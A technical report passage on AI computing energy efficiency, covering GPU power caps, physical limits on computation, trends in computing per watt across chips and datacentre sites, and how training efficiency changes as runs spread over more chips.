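An operator with a fixed power supply wants the most throughput per watt. As *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) points out, tokens per second per watt is the same as tokens per joule, so any saving in energy per token lets a site at its power limit serve more users. This seems to imply that operators should cap every GPU at its most efficient setting and use the spare power to run more GPUs.

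But each extra GPU also needs its share of a server. The eight-GPU H100 server that EPRI describes draws up to 1,275 watts per GPU, of which 575 go to fans, ordinary processors and other parts. Luo and colleagues measured a similar share, with 41–45% of their server's energy going to parts other than the GPUs. If those 575 watts stay the same when the GPU slows down, Mayr and colleagues' inference speeds give the following totals:

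| Cap per GPU | GPUs per MW of server power | H100 tokens per second | H200 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 784 | 1.72 million | 1.90 million |
| 600 W | 851 | 1.83 million | 1.95 million |
| 500 W | 930 | 1.89 million | 1.92 million |
| 400 W | 1,026 | 1.88 million | 1.85 million |
| 300 W | 1,143 | 1.68 million | 1.43 million |

The best power cap for the H100 is around 500 watts, which gives 10% more throughput from 19% more GPUs. For the H200, it is around 600 watts, and the gain is only 3%. If only GPU power were counted, the gain for the H100 would appear to be 46% at 400 watts, but the power used by the rest of the server cancels most of that advantage.

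Whether 10% is worth having depends on what limits the operator. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that five years of electricity for it costs about $3,000. Capping the chip at 500 watts would save up to $900 of that electricity but lose 7% of the chip's output, worth about $2,200. An operator that can buy as much power as it wants, or that is short of chips, should therefore run its chips at full speed.

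For a site that can't get more power, going from 784 H100s to 930 costs $4.4 million per megawatt at the same price per chip, and the added throughput costs nearly twice as much per token as the original throughput. That may still be worth paying if the site would otherwise wait years for a bigger grid connection.

Operators can slow some chips more than others. Colangelo and colleagues simulated a 30% power cut across 100 jobs and made deeper cuts to the jobs that would lose the least. This closed 63% of the gap between cutting every job equally and the best possible allocation.

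### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum on the energy ordinary computing uses. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate today takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 30,000 times as much.

Practical chips will reach other limits first. A circuit needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to store a bit reliably, each operation switches many transistors, and the wires between them need charging too. Ho and colleagues estimated how far designers could reduce the energy used in each of these ways. They assumed that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches and that voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. By sampling from these and other ranges, they reached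 a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16, assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. By that estimate, chips could become about 200 times as efficient as an H100, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. But the H100's rating only doubles each time the number of bits halves, and if energy followed that pattern, the central estimate would be about 800 times instead of 200.

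The estimate covers conventional digital chips, which keep memory and processing separate and turn the energy of each switch into heat. It mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out main memory access, which today uses hundreds of times as much energy as an operation. The limit is therefore likely to be lower for AI chips that fetch a lot of data.

Other researchers see less room for improvement. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023), published a month before that paper appeared online, place conventional chips only about a factor of 10 from their limit. Part of the difference is probably that the slides concern the energy of basic circuit operations, while Ho and colleagues also allow for simpler circuits that need fewer operations. Potapov (2026) argues in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* that Landauer's minimum is too optimistic because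 it applies only to infinitely slow operations. But that minimum is so far below the energy today's chips use that raising it somewhat would not change the near-term outlook.

Reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy in each switch instead of losing it as heat, could go beyond these limits, but it would need very different circuits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts the 200-fold estimate for today's technology and estimates a gain of about a million-fold if chips approach Landauer's limit, with more possible from reversible designs.

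If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports, a 200-fold gain over the H100 would take about 16 years and a 10-fold gain about 7. If efficiency then stopped improving, doubling computing capacity would require doubling the power, so power would become a better guide to capacity than it is now.

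## How computing per watt has changed, and how much it differs between sites

Computing per watt has roughly doubled every two years for single chips, whole supercomputers and the largest datacentres. But added power has contributed more than twice as much as better efficiency to the growth of computing.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that leading chips' rated 16-bit speed per watt rises 40% a year, counting only the chips' own power and excluding servers and cooling. The estimate dates from October 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about the same rate for 2025. In 2024, the H100 was rated at 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt and Meta's in-house MTIA chip at 2.1 trillion, about 50% more, which is a larger gap than a year of improvement at the estimated rate.

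Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, arrived after that estimate. By the figures in the 1 GW budget, Blackwell's GB200 has 46% more 8-bit computing speed per watt of chip power than an H100. At the trend rate of 40% a year, that gain would take a little over a year. But H100s became common in 2023, and Colossus 2 opened its first GB200 cluster in October 2025, so progress between these two generations was slower than the trend.

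The gain is bigger if we count the servers and networks around the chips. The next table shows each site's IT power divided by its number of chips. The GB200 figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The figures for TPUs and B300s, which are later Blackwell GPUs, come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its site estimates.

| Chip and site | Number of chips | H100-equivalents per chip | IT watts per chip | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
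|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, Colossus 1, early 2025 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 1,390 | 719 |
| GB200, first part of Colossus 2 | 110,000 | 2.5 | 2,170 | 1,163 |
| B300, Meta's Los Lunas site | 53,100 | 2.5 | 2,220 | 1,136 |
| TPUv7, Anthropic's Lake Mariner site | 125,600 | 2.3 | 1,670 | 1,395 |

The GB200s provide 62% more computing per megawatt of IT power than the H100s and H200s. This exceeds the 46% gain per watt of chip power mainly because GPUs take a larger share of the power in a GB200 rack than in a common H100 server. Google's TPUv7 does better still, with 23% more computing per megawatt than the B300.

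Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, so far appears in the log only in projections. One projection, for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, has 196,800 Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s, for a total of 2.25 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the B300s' share leaves about 8.8 H100-equivalents per Rubin chip, or 3.5 times the speed of a B300. Computing per watt will improve by less than that if each Rubin chip draws more power than a B300.

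### Whole supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the longest record for complete machines. It covers about 500 systems and fits trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Rated 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, site power by 2.0, and performance per watt of site power by 1.34 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43).

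The number of chips in these machines grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year, so power per chip grew by about 25% a year. Some of each new chip's extra speed therefore came from extra electricity.

The annual growth rates for power (2.0) and performance per watt (1.34) multiply to 2.68, not the 2.5 reported for performance. Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately. If all three fits used the same systems and unrounded figures, the rates would multiply exactly, because the logarithm of performance per watt is the logarithm of performance minus the logarithm of power, and ordinary trend lines preserve that subtraction. Missing data or rounding breaks the match. Most of the gap seems to come from rounding. The paper's doubling times of 9 months for performance and 13 months for power work out to growth of 2.52 and 1.90 times a year, and their ratio is 1.33, close to the reported 1.34.

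Small mismatches like this grow in long forecasts. Over five years, an improvement of 1.25 times a year (2.5 ÷ 2.0) multiplies computing per watt by 3.1, while 1.34 times a year multiplies it by 4.3.

Nearly all the efficiency gain came from better chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that lower PUE contributed less than 5% a year. Where they had to estimate a machine's power, they assumed that chips take a fixed share of IT power, so their trend could miss savings from better server design.

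Individual machines can be far from the trend. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the leader in 2019 and used 13 MW. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had more than 50 times the performance and used about 300 MW, or 23 times the power. Computing per watt therefore only slightly more than doubled between the two, whereas growth of 34% a year would have raised it nearly sixfold.

### Record sites

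Since mid-2024, the largest datacentres have grown faster than the earlier supercomputers did. Epoch AI fitted a trend to six successive records for IT power, from 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in Nebraska in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. The record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every 10 months. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year over nearly the same period, doubling every 7 months.

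Computing doubles 1/7 of a time each month and power 1/10 of a time. The difference is the growth in computing per watt:

1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70 doublings a month

That is one doubling about every 23 months, or 43% a year.

This is very close to the 40% for chips, but the agreement is weak evidence. Epoch AI infers most sites' computing from their power and the chips it assumes they use, so chip efficiency is already built into the result. The site with the most power is also often different from the site with the most computing. In late May 2026, New Carlisle had the most power, while Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had the most computing.

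The 43% figure is also uncertain because it's the small difference between two fast growth rates. The 90% confidence interval for power growth runs from 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. If computing grew exactly 3.3 times a year, computing per watt could have grown by 22% to 74% a year. Epoch AI also simulated errors in its site estimates, and the resulting trends ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year for power and from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year for computing.

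We can avoid mixing different sites by comparing those that held both records at once. Papillion held both in August 2024, Colossus 1 held both in February 2025, and Colossus 2 holds both now. From Papillion to Colossus 2, computing per megawatt rose from about 340 H100-equivalents to 1,184, or about 70% a year. From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, it rose by about a third a year. Papillion probably ran older TPUs, which makes the increase from Papillion look larger.

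Power growth may soon slow. Three planned sites on Epoch AI's list would set power records in 2028, but each would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. A trend fitted to the planned records gives growth of 1.5 times a year, although Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. If power grew at that rate while efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, computing at the largest site would grow 2.1 times a year instead of 3.3.

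Epoch AI's projections for computing looked better in June 2026. They showed little growth beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend when the Cedar Rapids site and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana open. But in October, Epoch AI cut its Cedar Rapids projection by 39%.

### How much of the growth came from power

Computing is power multiplied by computing per watt, so the logarithms of their growth add up. Power's share of the growth is

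ln(growth in power) ÷ ln(growth in computing)

and efficiency accounts for the rest. For record sites, power's share is (1/10) ÷ (1/7), or 70%.

The same calculation works for a single developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the datacentres it rents.

| End of year | OpenAI's power | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
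|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 670 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 890 |

Each year, power roughly tripled and computing grew about fourfold. Computing per watt grew about 34% a year, and power accounts for 79% of the growth in computing.

| What grew | Computing, per year | Power, per year | Computing per watt, per year | Power's share of growth |
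|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten supercomputers, 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.34 times | 68–76%, depending on the rates used |
| Record sites, mid-2024 to mid-2026 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.43 times | 70% |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1 times | 3.1 times | 1.34 times | 79% |

OpenAI disclosed its power figures, but Epoch AI calculated the computing capacity from them by assuming which Nvidia chips OpenAI used each year. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible hourly GPU prices and got a broadly similar amount of computing. The 2023 power figure is also heavily rounded. If the true value was 0.25 GW instead of 0.2 GW, power grew 7.6-fold over the two years instead of 9.5-fold, and its share of the growth in computing falls to 72%.

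We can't infer from these shares what would have happened without the added power, because companies get much of their efficiency gain by filling new sites with new chips. Suppose new chips improve by 40% a year and a company never retires old ones. If its power triples every year, its fleet's computing per watt settles at about 77% of the newest chips' level. If its power grows by 20% a year, that figure is about 35%. A company whose power stops growing gets no efficiency gain from new chips unless it replaces its existing chips.

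### Three sites on the same date

Sites running at the same time still differ widely in computing per watt. The estimates below are all for late November 2026. The Colossus 2 and New Carlisle totals come from Epoch AI's main dataset, and the Horinger figures come from *Huawei Horinger*, its profile of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

| Site | Main chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
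|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 789 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |

Each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports 1.5 times as much computing as a megawatt at New Carlisle and 2.5 times as much as one at Horinger.

The chips explain most of this. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. By Epoch AI's figures, each has about 0.6 of an H100's speed and needs about 800 watts of IT power. A GB200 needs 2.7 times as much power as a Trainium2 but is 4.2 times as fast. The chips at Horinger average 0.72 of an H100's speed and need about 1,500 watts each, which is nearly twice a Trainium2's power for only 20% more speed.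 Huawei can't get chips made with the most advanced processes. Epoch AI explains that it is limited to the 5–7 nanometre class, whose transistors generally need more energy for each operation.

Sites with similar chips have similar ratios of computing to power. The Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus sites have between 1,139 and 1,237 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to the figure for Colossus 2. Two Amazon sites in Mississippi, which Epoch AI describes in *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland*, have about 750, nearly the same as the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle. These estimates exaggerate the similarity because Epoch AI generally assumes the same efficiency wherever it assumes the same chip.

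A site's computing per megawatt can also change as it expands. The two buildings that opened at New Carlisle in October 2026 have 1,039 H100-equivalents per megawatt, almost the same as the 1,045 that Epoch AI projects for later buildings with Trainium3 chips. This suggests Epoch AI assumed newer chips for these two buildings too, although its profile lists only Trainium2.

Expansion could lower a site's computing per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to open a building in early 2028 with about 75,600 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, which would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW. The new building would provide only 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, lowering the figure for the whole site to about 400.

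### Error bars and what the unit leaves out

For sites that set a computing record, Epoch AI expects its computing estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. The factor is 1.5 for other sites, and 1.4 for estimates of IT power. An error in the power estimate usually causes a similar error in the computing estimate, so it mostly cancels when we divide computing by power, but an error from a wrong guess about the chips doesn't cancel.

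Two revisions from November 2026 illustrate this. Epoch AI lowered its estimates of Horinger's power from 184 to 170 MW and its computing from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, which barely changed the ratio. For another Huawei site, in Wuhu, Epoch AI revised its estimate of the chip mix. The power estimate stayed almost the same, but the computing estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, which lowered the ratio from 487 to 269 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

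The evidence about chips is best for Colossus 2, because SpaceX disclosed the site's chip count and megawatts to investors. Amazon confirmed New Carlisle's chip count but not its power. If the power figure for New Carlisle is off by a factor of 1.4, correcting it would remove most of the site's 1.5-fold gap with Colossus 2. The 2.5-fold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger is harder to attribute to error, unless Epoch AI is wrong about Horinger's chips as well as its power.

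Besides utilisation, H100-equivalents leave out networks, memory and speed in other number formats. At Colossus 2, a cluster of 110,000 GB300 chips counts as the same computing capacity as the earlier cluster of 110,000 GB200s but needs 5% more IT power. The newer chip is slightly worse per watt by this measure because Nvidia mainly improved its memory and its speed on 4-bit numbers. Many of the chips that Epoch AI added to its Wuhu estimate are Nvidia H20s, which are much slower than H100s at arithmetic but have faster memory, so the site may be more useful for inference than its total suggests.

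The ratios also leave out cooling and other building overheads. If we apply Epoch AI's usual peak PUEs, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceXAI, New Carlisle has about 660 H100-equivalents per megawatt of site power and Colossus 2 has about 850. This reduces Colossus 2's lead from 50% to 29%. New Carlisle cools its chips directly with outside air, so its overhead may differ from the default.

### Converting planned gigawatts into computing

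Converting a forecast in gigawatts into computing capacity requires a chip generation and a date. Epoch AI's projections imply that in early 2028 a gigawatt of IT power would run about 400,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, 910,000 at New Carlisle and roughly 2.2 million at Hyperion. The Hyperion figure is rough because it combines projections that Epoch AI published three months apart.

Even for a single company, how much computing a gigawatt can run depends on the date. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, 12 GW would run about 11 million H100-equivalents. If the company's computing per watt keeps improving by 34% a year until the end of 2027, the same power would run about 19 million.

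Forecasts further ahead depend even more on the assumed chips. Epoch AI's supercomputer data lists a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which Epoch AI calls a very rough estimate based on the stated power and completion year. With Colossus 2's chips and a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus would have about 4.2 million. Four years of improvement at the trend rate of 40% a year would raise that to about 16 million, so Epoch AI's estimate implies slightly faster progress than the trend.

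The forecast must also state whether its gigawatts are total facility power or IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed total facility power for each site, but the current rankings use IT power. Total power is typically 20–50% higher, so anyone who divides a site's computing capacity by the old figure and then by the new one will find an efficiency gain of that size even if the site has not changed.

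## What happens when more powered chips join one training run

Doubling the number of powered chips doubles a site's rated FLOP/s, but chips working on the same training run have to exchange results and wait for one another. Utilisation, the last factor in the identity, can therefore fall as a run gets bigger. In a 2024 test on up to 2,048 GPUs, 1% more power yielded roughly 0.85% more computing. Newer hardware and software lose much less at that size. But very large runs fail more often, and a run can usefully process only so much data at once.

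### How chips divide a training run

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, the chips calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors on that text, and then the chips update all the parameters at once. The calculated changes are called gradients. Each step needs the parameters from the step before, so the steps must run in order, and chips can only share the work within a step.

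In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. They then add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter at every step. That amount doesn't depend on how much text the group processes, so a group that processes more text per step spends a smaller share of its time communicating.

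Large models don't fit in one chip's memory. In sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest from other chips just before it needs them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, a paper from Nvidia (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), reports that this takes at least 1.5 times as much communication as data parallelism without sharding.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across chips, with every chip holding part of every matrix. Each chip calculates a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before the model's next layer can start. A model can have over a hundred layers, so the chips exchange data hundreds of times per training step and can do little else during each exchange. Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism only among chips with very fast connections. In Fan and colleagues' cluster, Nvidia's NVLink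 connects 72 GPUs in a rack at 900 gigabytes a second per GPU, nine times the speed of the network between racks.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. The first group of chips holds the first few layers and passes its results to the group with the next few. This sends little data, but some groups have nothing to do while the line fills and empties. With p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share in a simple pipeline is

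(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

When eight groups of chips process a batch split into eight pieces, each group is idle 47% of the time. Splitting the batch into 64 pieces reduces that to 10%, but smaller pieces make each chip's matrix multiplications less efficient.

Large runs combine these methods. Many models also contain "experts", sets of parameters that each process only some of the tokens. Developers can put different experts on different chips, which then send each token to the chips holding the experts that will process it.

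### Fixed jobs and growing jobs

How much extra chips help depends on whether the job grows with the machine. Amdahl's law covers a job of fixed size. If a share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 1% of a job must run serially, 1,000 processors finish it 91 times as fast as one, and no number of processors could finish it more than 100 times as fast. At 1,000 processors, the elasticity is 0.09, so 10% more processors increase speed by about 0.9%.

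Gustafson's law applies when the job grows with the machine. The serial part takes the same time, while the parallel part expands. If the serial part takes 1% of the time on the large machine, 1,000 processors do 0.01 + 0.99 × 1,000, or about 990 times as much work as one processor in the same time. Work grows almost in proportion to the number of processors, so the elasticity is almost exactly 1.

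In strong scaling tests, engineers add chips to a fixed job. In weak scaling tests, they keep the work per chip fixed, so the job grows with the number of chips. Training follows Gustafson's law, which describes weak scaling, fairly well while developers can enlarge the batch as they add chips. Once a larger batch stops helping, training behaves more like the fixed job in Amdahl's law.

### A test with 2,048 H100s

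Researchers from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University measured throughput and power on up to 2,048 H100s in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024). They mainly trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using only sharded data parallelism. In the weak-scaling test, each GPU processed two 4,096-token passages per step, however many GPUs were in use.

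With up to 128 GPUs, the chips could do most of their communication while calculating. With more GPUs, communication took longer than the calculations that could run at the same time, so the chips had to wait.

| | 128 GPUs | 2,048 GPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per GPU, relative | 100% | 63% | −37% |
| Power per GPU | 658 W | 620 W | −6% |
| Total throughput, relative | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 times |
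| Total GPU power | 84 kW | 1,270 kW | 15.1 times |

The larger cluster did 10 times the work for 15 times the power, so each token took about 50% more energy. The elasticity is ln 10.0 ÷ ln 15.1, or about 0.85. It is 0.83 when measured against power capacity, which grew 16-fold because every GPU has the same rating. Both figures are averages over four doublings, and the last doubling probably added less than the first.

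In the strong-scaling test, the whole cluster shared a fixed batch of 32 passages. Going from 16 GPUs to 256 cut MFU from 40% to less than 15%, even though the researchers chose the best mix of parallelism for each cluster size. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did at most six times as much work in the same time, an elasticity of no more than 0.65.

This is a harsh test because the batch held only about 131,000 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens to train its V3 model, according to Epoch AI. But the problem persisted at larger sizes. With fixed batches on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, Fernandez and colleagues saw MFU fall by more than 30% for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

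### Why waiting chips still draw power

The GPUs in the weak-scaling test lost 37% of their working time but still averaged 620 watts. If they had dropped to idle power during that lost time, about 140 watts for an H100, they would have averaged about 465 watts.

A GPU still draws power while it waits for data. Programs running on it send and receive data and keep checking whether more has arrived. The clock usually stays high and the memory stays active, so the chip can start calculating again immediately. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a GPU can appear busy while its MFU drops, if moving data limits its speed. A site's electricity use is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work a training run is doing.

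Faster chips can make the waiting worse. Fernandez and colleagues also compared the H100 with its predecessor, Nvidia's A100 GPU. The H100's rated 16-bit speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but its NVLink is only 1.5 times as fast. With the best parallelism for each chip, MFU fell from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100, so the H100 did only about 2.2 times as much useful work in the same time.

### How much of the loss engineers have recovered

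The 0.85 elasticity depends heavily on using data parallelism alone. In the same study, adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised throughput by 53% and power draw by about 30 watts per GPU. This increased throughput per GPU from 63% to about 96% of its level at 128 GPUs.

That would lift the elasticity to about 0.99 if the 128-GPU run gained nothing from the same change. It may have gained a little, since the researchers found that tensor parallelism already helped at 256 GPUs. Even so, most of the loss came from how the researchers divided the work, so we can't infer much from it about how much well-tuned runs lose.

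Fan and colleagues have since tested much larger clusters of Nvidia's GB300s. Their method starts fetching parameters early, and each matrix multiplication waits only for the parameters it needs, whereas an older method waits for all the parameters in a block of layers. For a test model based on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut throughput per GPU by 21% with the older method and 2% with the new one. At 512 GPUs, the time lost with the older method varied widely from step to step, mostly because GPUs were waiting for the last one in their group to start.

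Their largest test used a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 130 billion are active for each token.

| Test | GPUs | Total useful speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch grows with the cluster | 4,096 to 12,288 | 4.42 to 13.03 | 0.98 |
| Fixed batch | 6,144 to 12,288 | 7.10 to 13.03 | 0.88 |

These elasticities are with respect to the number of GPUs, and they equal power elasticities if power draw per GPU stays the same. They come from the chips' manufacturer and leave out time lost to failures. But they cover six times as many GPUs as the 2024 test and make it hard to argue that communication alone causes large losses at this size.

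### Utilisation in recent runs

Scaling efficiency only compares a large run with a smaller one, so it can be high even when utilisation is low. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports how fast three types of Nvidia GPU train DeepSeek-V3. Reflection, a company that releases open models, gives figures for its own training in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its Beam model has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token.

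| Model and GPU | Main number format | Useful trillion operations a second per GPU | Share of rated speed in that format |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 25% |
| Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model, 12,288 GB300s | 8-bit | 1,060 | 21% |
| Beam, 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 473 | 19% |

The shares assume that a Blackwell GPU can do 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit operations. Reflection reports 21% for Beam because it divides by a lower rating of 2,250 trillion.

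All of these runs achieved around a fifth or a quarter of their chips' rated speed. The estimate for the invented site used 8-bit ratings and 40% utilisation, so the site would have about half as much useful computing if its chips performed like the chips in these runs. That lowers the average return on power, but it doesn't by itself lower the elasticity.

MFU figures are easy to misread because many developers divide by the chip's 16-bit rating even when they train with fewer bits. By that measure, Nvidia's largest run reached 42%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that a run that uses 4-bit numbers can exceed 100%.

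MFU tends to be lower in later stages of training. When Reflection trained Beam on longer documents, MFU fell to 13.7%, then to 7.7% for the longest. *EngGPT2* (2026), on a much smaller training project, reports an average MFU of 21%, but well below 10% in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

Utilisation fell from the A100 to the H100, but newer hardware has at least stopped the decline. The GB200 trains DeepSeek-V3 2.8 times as fast as the H100, although it is rated only 2.5 times as fast. Based on the IT power per chip at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, this speedup amounts to about 1.8 times as much useful computing per watt. Some of the gain may come from using fewer GPUs in the Blackwell tests, but fast connections among 72 GPUs instead of eight surely help.

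### Critical batch size

Chips can run at full speed and still waste work if the batch is too large. The gradient calculated from a batch of text is an estimate, much as an opinion poll estimates how a country will vote. A larger batch makes the estimate more precise, but beyond some point the extra precision barely improves the next training step. The batch size at which returns start to diminish sharply is called the critical batch size.

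A formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite describes the trade-off:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Doubling the batch doubles the computing per step. It brings 83% more progress per step at a tenth of the critical batch size, but only 33% more at the critical size. MFU doesn't reflect this smaller gain because it measures only the operations performed, not how much the model learns from them.

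The critical batch size grows during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found a similar trend in both. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps than the original run, with slightly better results.

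*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data, but hardly at all with model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a published fit of 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47. Epoch AI uses another fit, in which the critical batch size grows with the square root of training tokens and reaches 1.1 billion for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

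To see what this means for the number of chips, suppose each GPU processes one 8,192-token passage per step, as in Nvidia's largest test.

| Training data | Critical batch size, first fit | GPUs | Critical batch size, second fit | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens | 41 million tokens | 5,000 | 110 million tokens | 13,400 |
| 2,000 trillion tokens | 356 million tokens | 43,000 | 1.1 billion tokens | 134,000 |

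Developers can exceed these limits by spreading each passage over several chips or using more tensor and pipeline parallelism. But each chip then has less to calculate between exchanges, which brings back the communication problem. The two fits also differ by a factor of about three, and the second row relies on extrapolating both a long way.

### Data-movement limits

Training on 100 times as much data raises the critical batch size only 9- or 10-fold. If the model also grows 100-fold, the run needs 10,000 times as many operations. To finish in the same time, it must use 10,000 times as many equally fast chips, but increasing the batch size can put only a small part of that increase to use.

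Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far developers could scale up a training run. They treat a language model as a stack of large matrix multiplications and account for the limits imposed by memory, network speed, communication delays and batch size. For each size of run, their program tries every way of combining the kinds of parallelism to find the smallest cluster that can finish within three months.

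They define the end of efficient growth as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that use all their parameters for every token, it depends on the assumptions as follows:

| Assumption | Utilisation falls below the threshold at |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight, standard networks | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Communication and chip delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
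| NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Standard hardware, but critical batch size grows much faster | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Past the first threshold, adding chips still increases computing, but less than proportionally. The researchers expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs while network speed is the limit. That implies that the elasticity of computing with respect to the number of GPUs is between 0.67 and 0.75.

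The elasticity eventually drops to zero because even infinitely many chips can't remove the delays in a serial process. The researchers' assumptions give the following rough limit:

1. A model with 100 blocks needs 400 multiplications in a row per step, 200 to process the text and 200 to calculate gradients.
2. Each takes at least 9 millionths of a second, so a step takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second.
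3. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion such steps.
4. At 4 million tokens a step, the run can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. With 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter for each token, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Doubling the batch in this calculation doubles both the data and the size of the model, so the limit quadruples. The result is therefore very sensitive to how fast the critical batch size grows. The baseline assumes the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, while the optimistic case uses roughly the cube root. If data and model size grow together, the two fits in the previous table imply roughly the fourth root, which lies between the two cases. The true threshold on H100s is therefore probably above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

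Known training runs are still smaller than even that baseline. Grok 4's training run, the largest known when Epoch AI examined the question in October 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 4 GW of GB200 racks for 100 days. Those racks connect 72 GPUs, instead of eight, at NVLink speeds, which should raise the threshold further.

### Failures and restarts

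Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail. In an ordinary run, one failed GPU stops all the others, because each step needs results from every chip. More chips mean more frequent failures, and larger clusters also take longer to restart.

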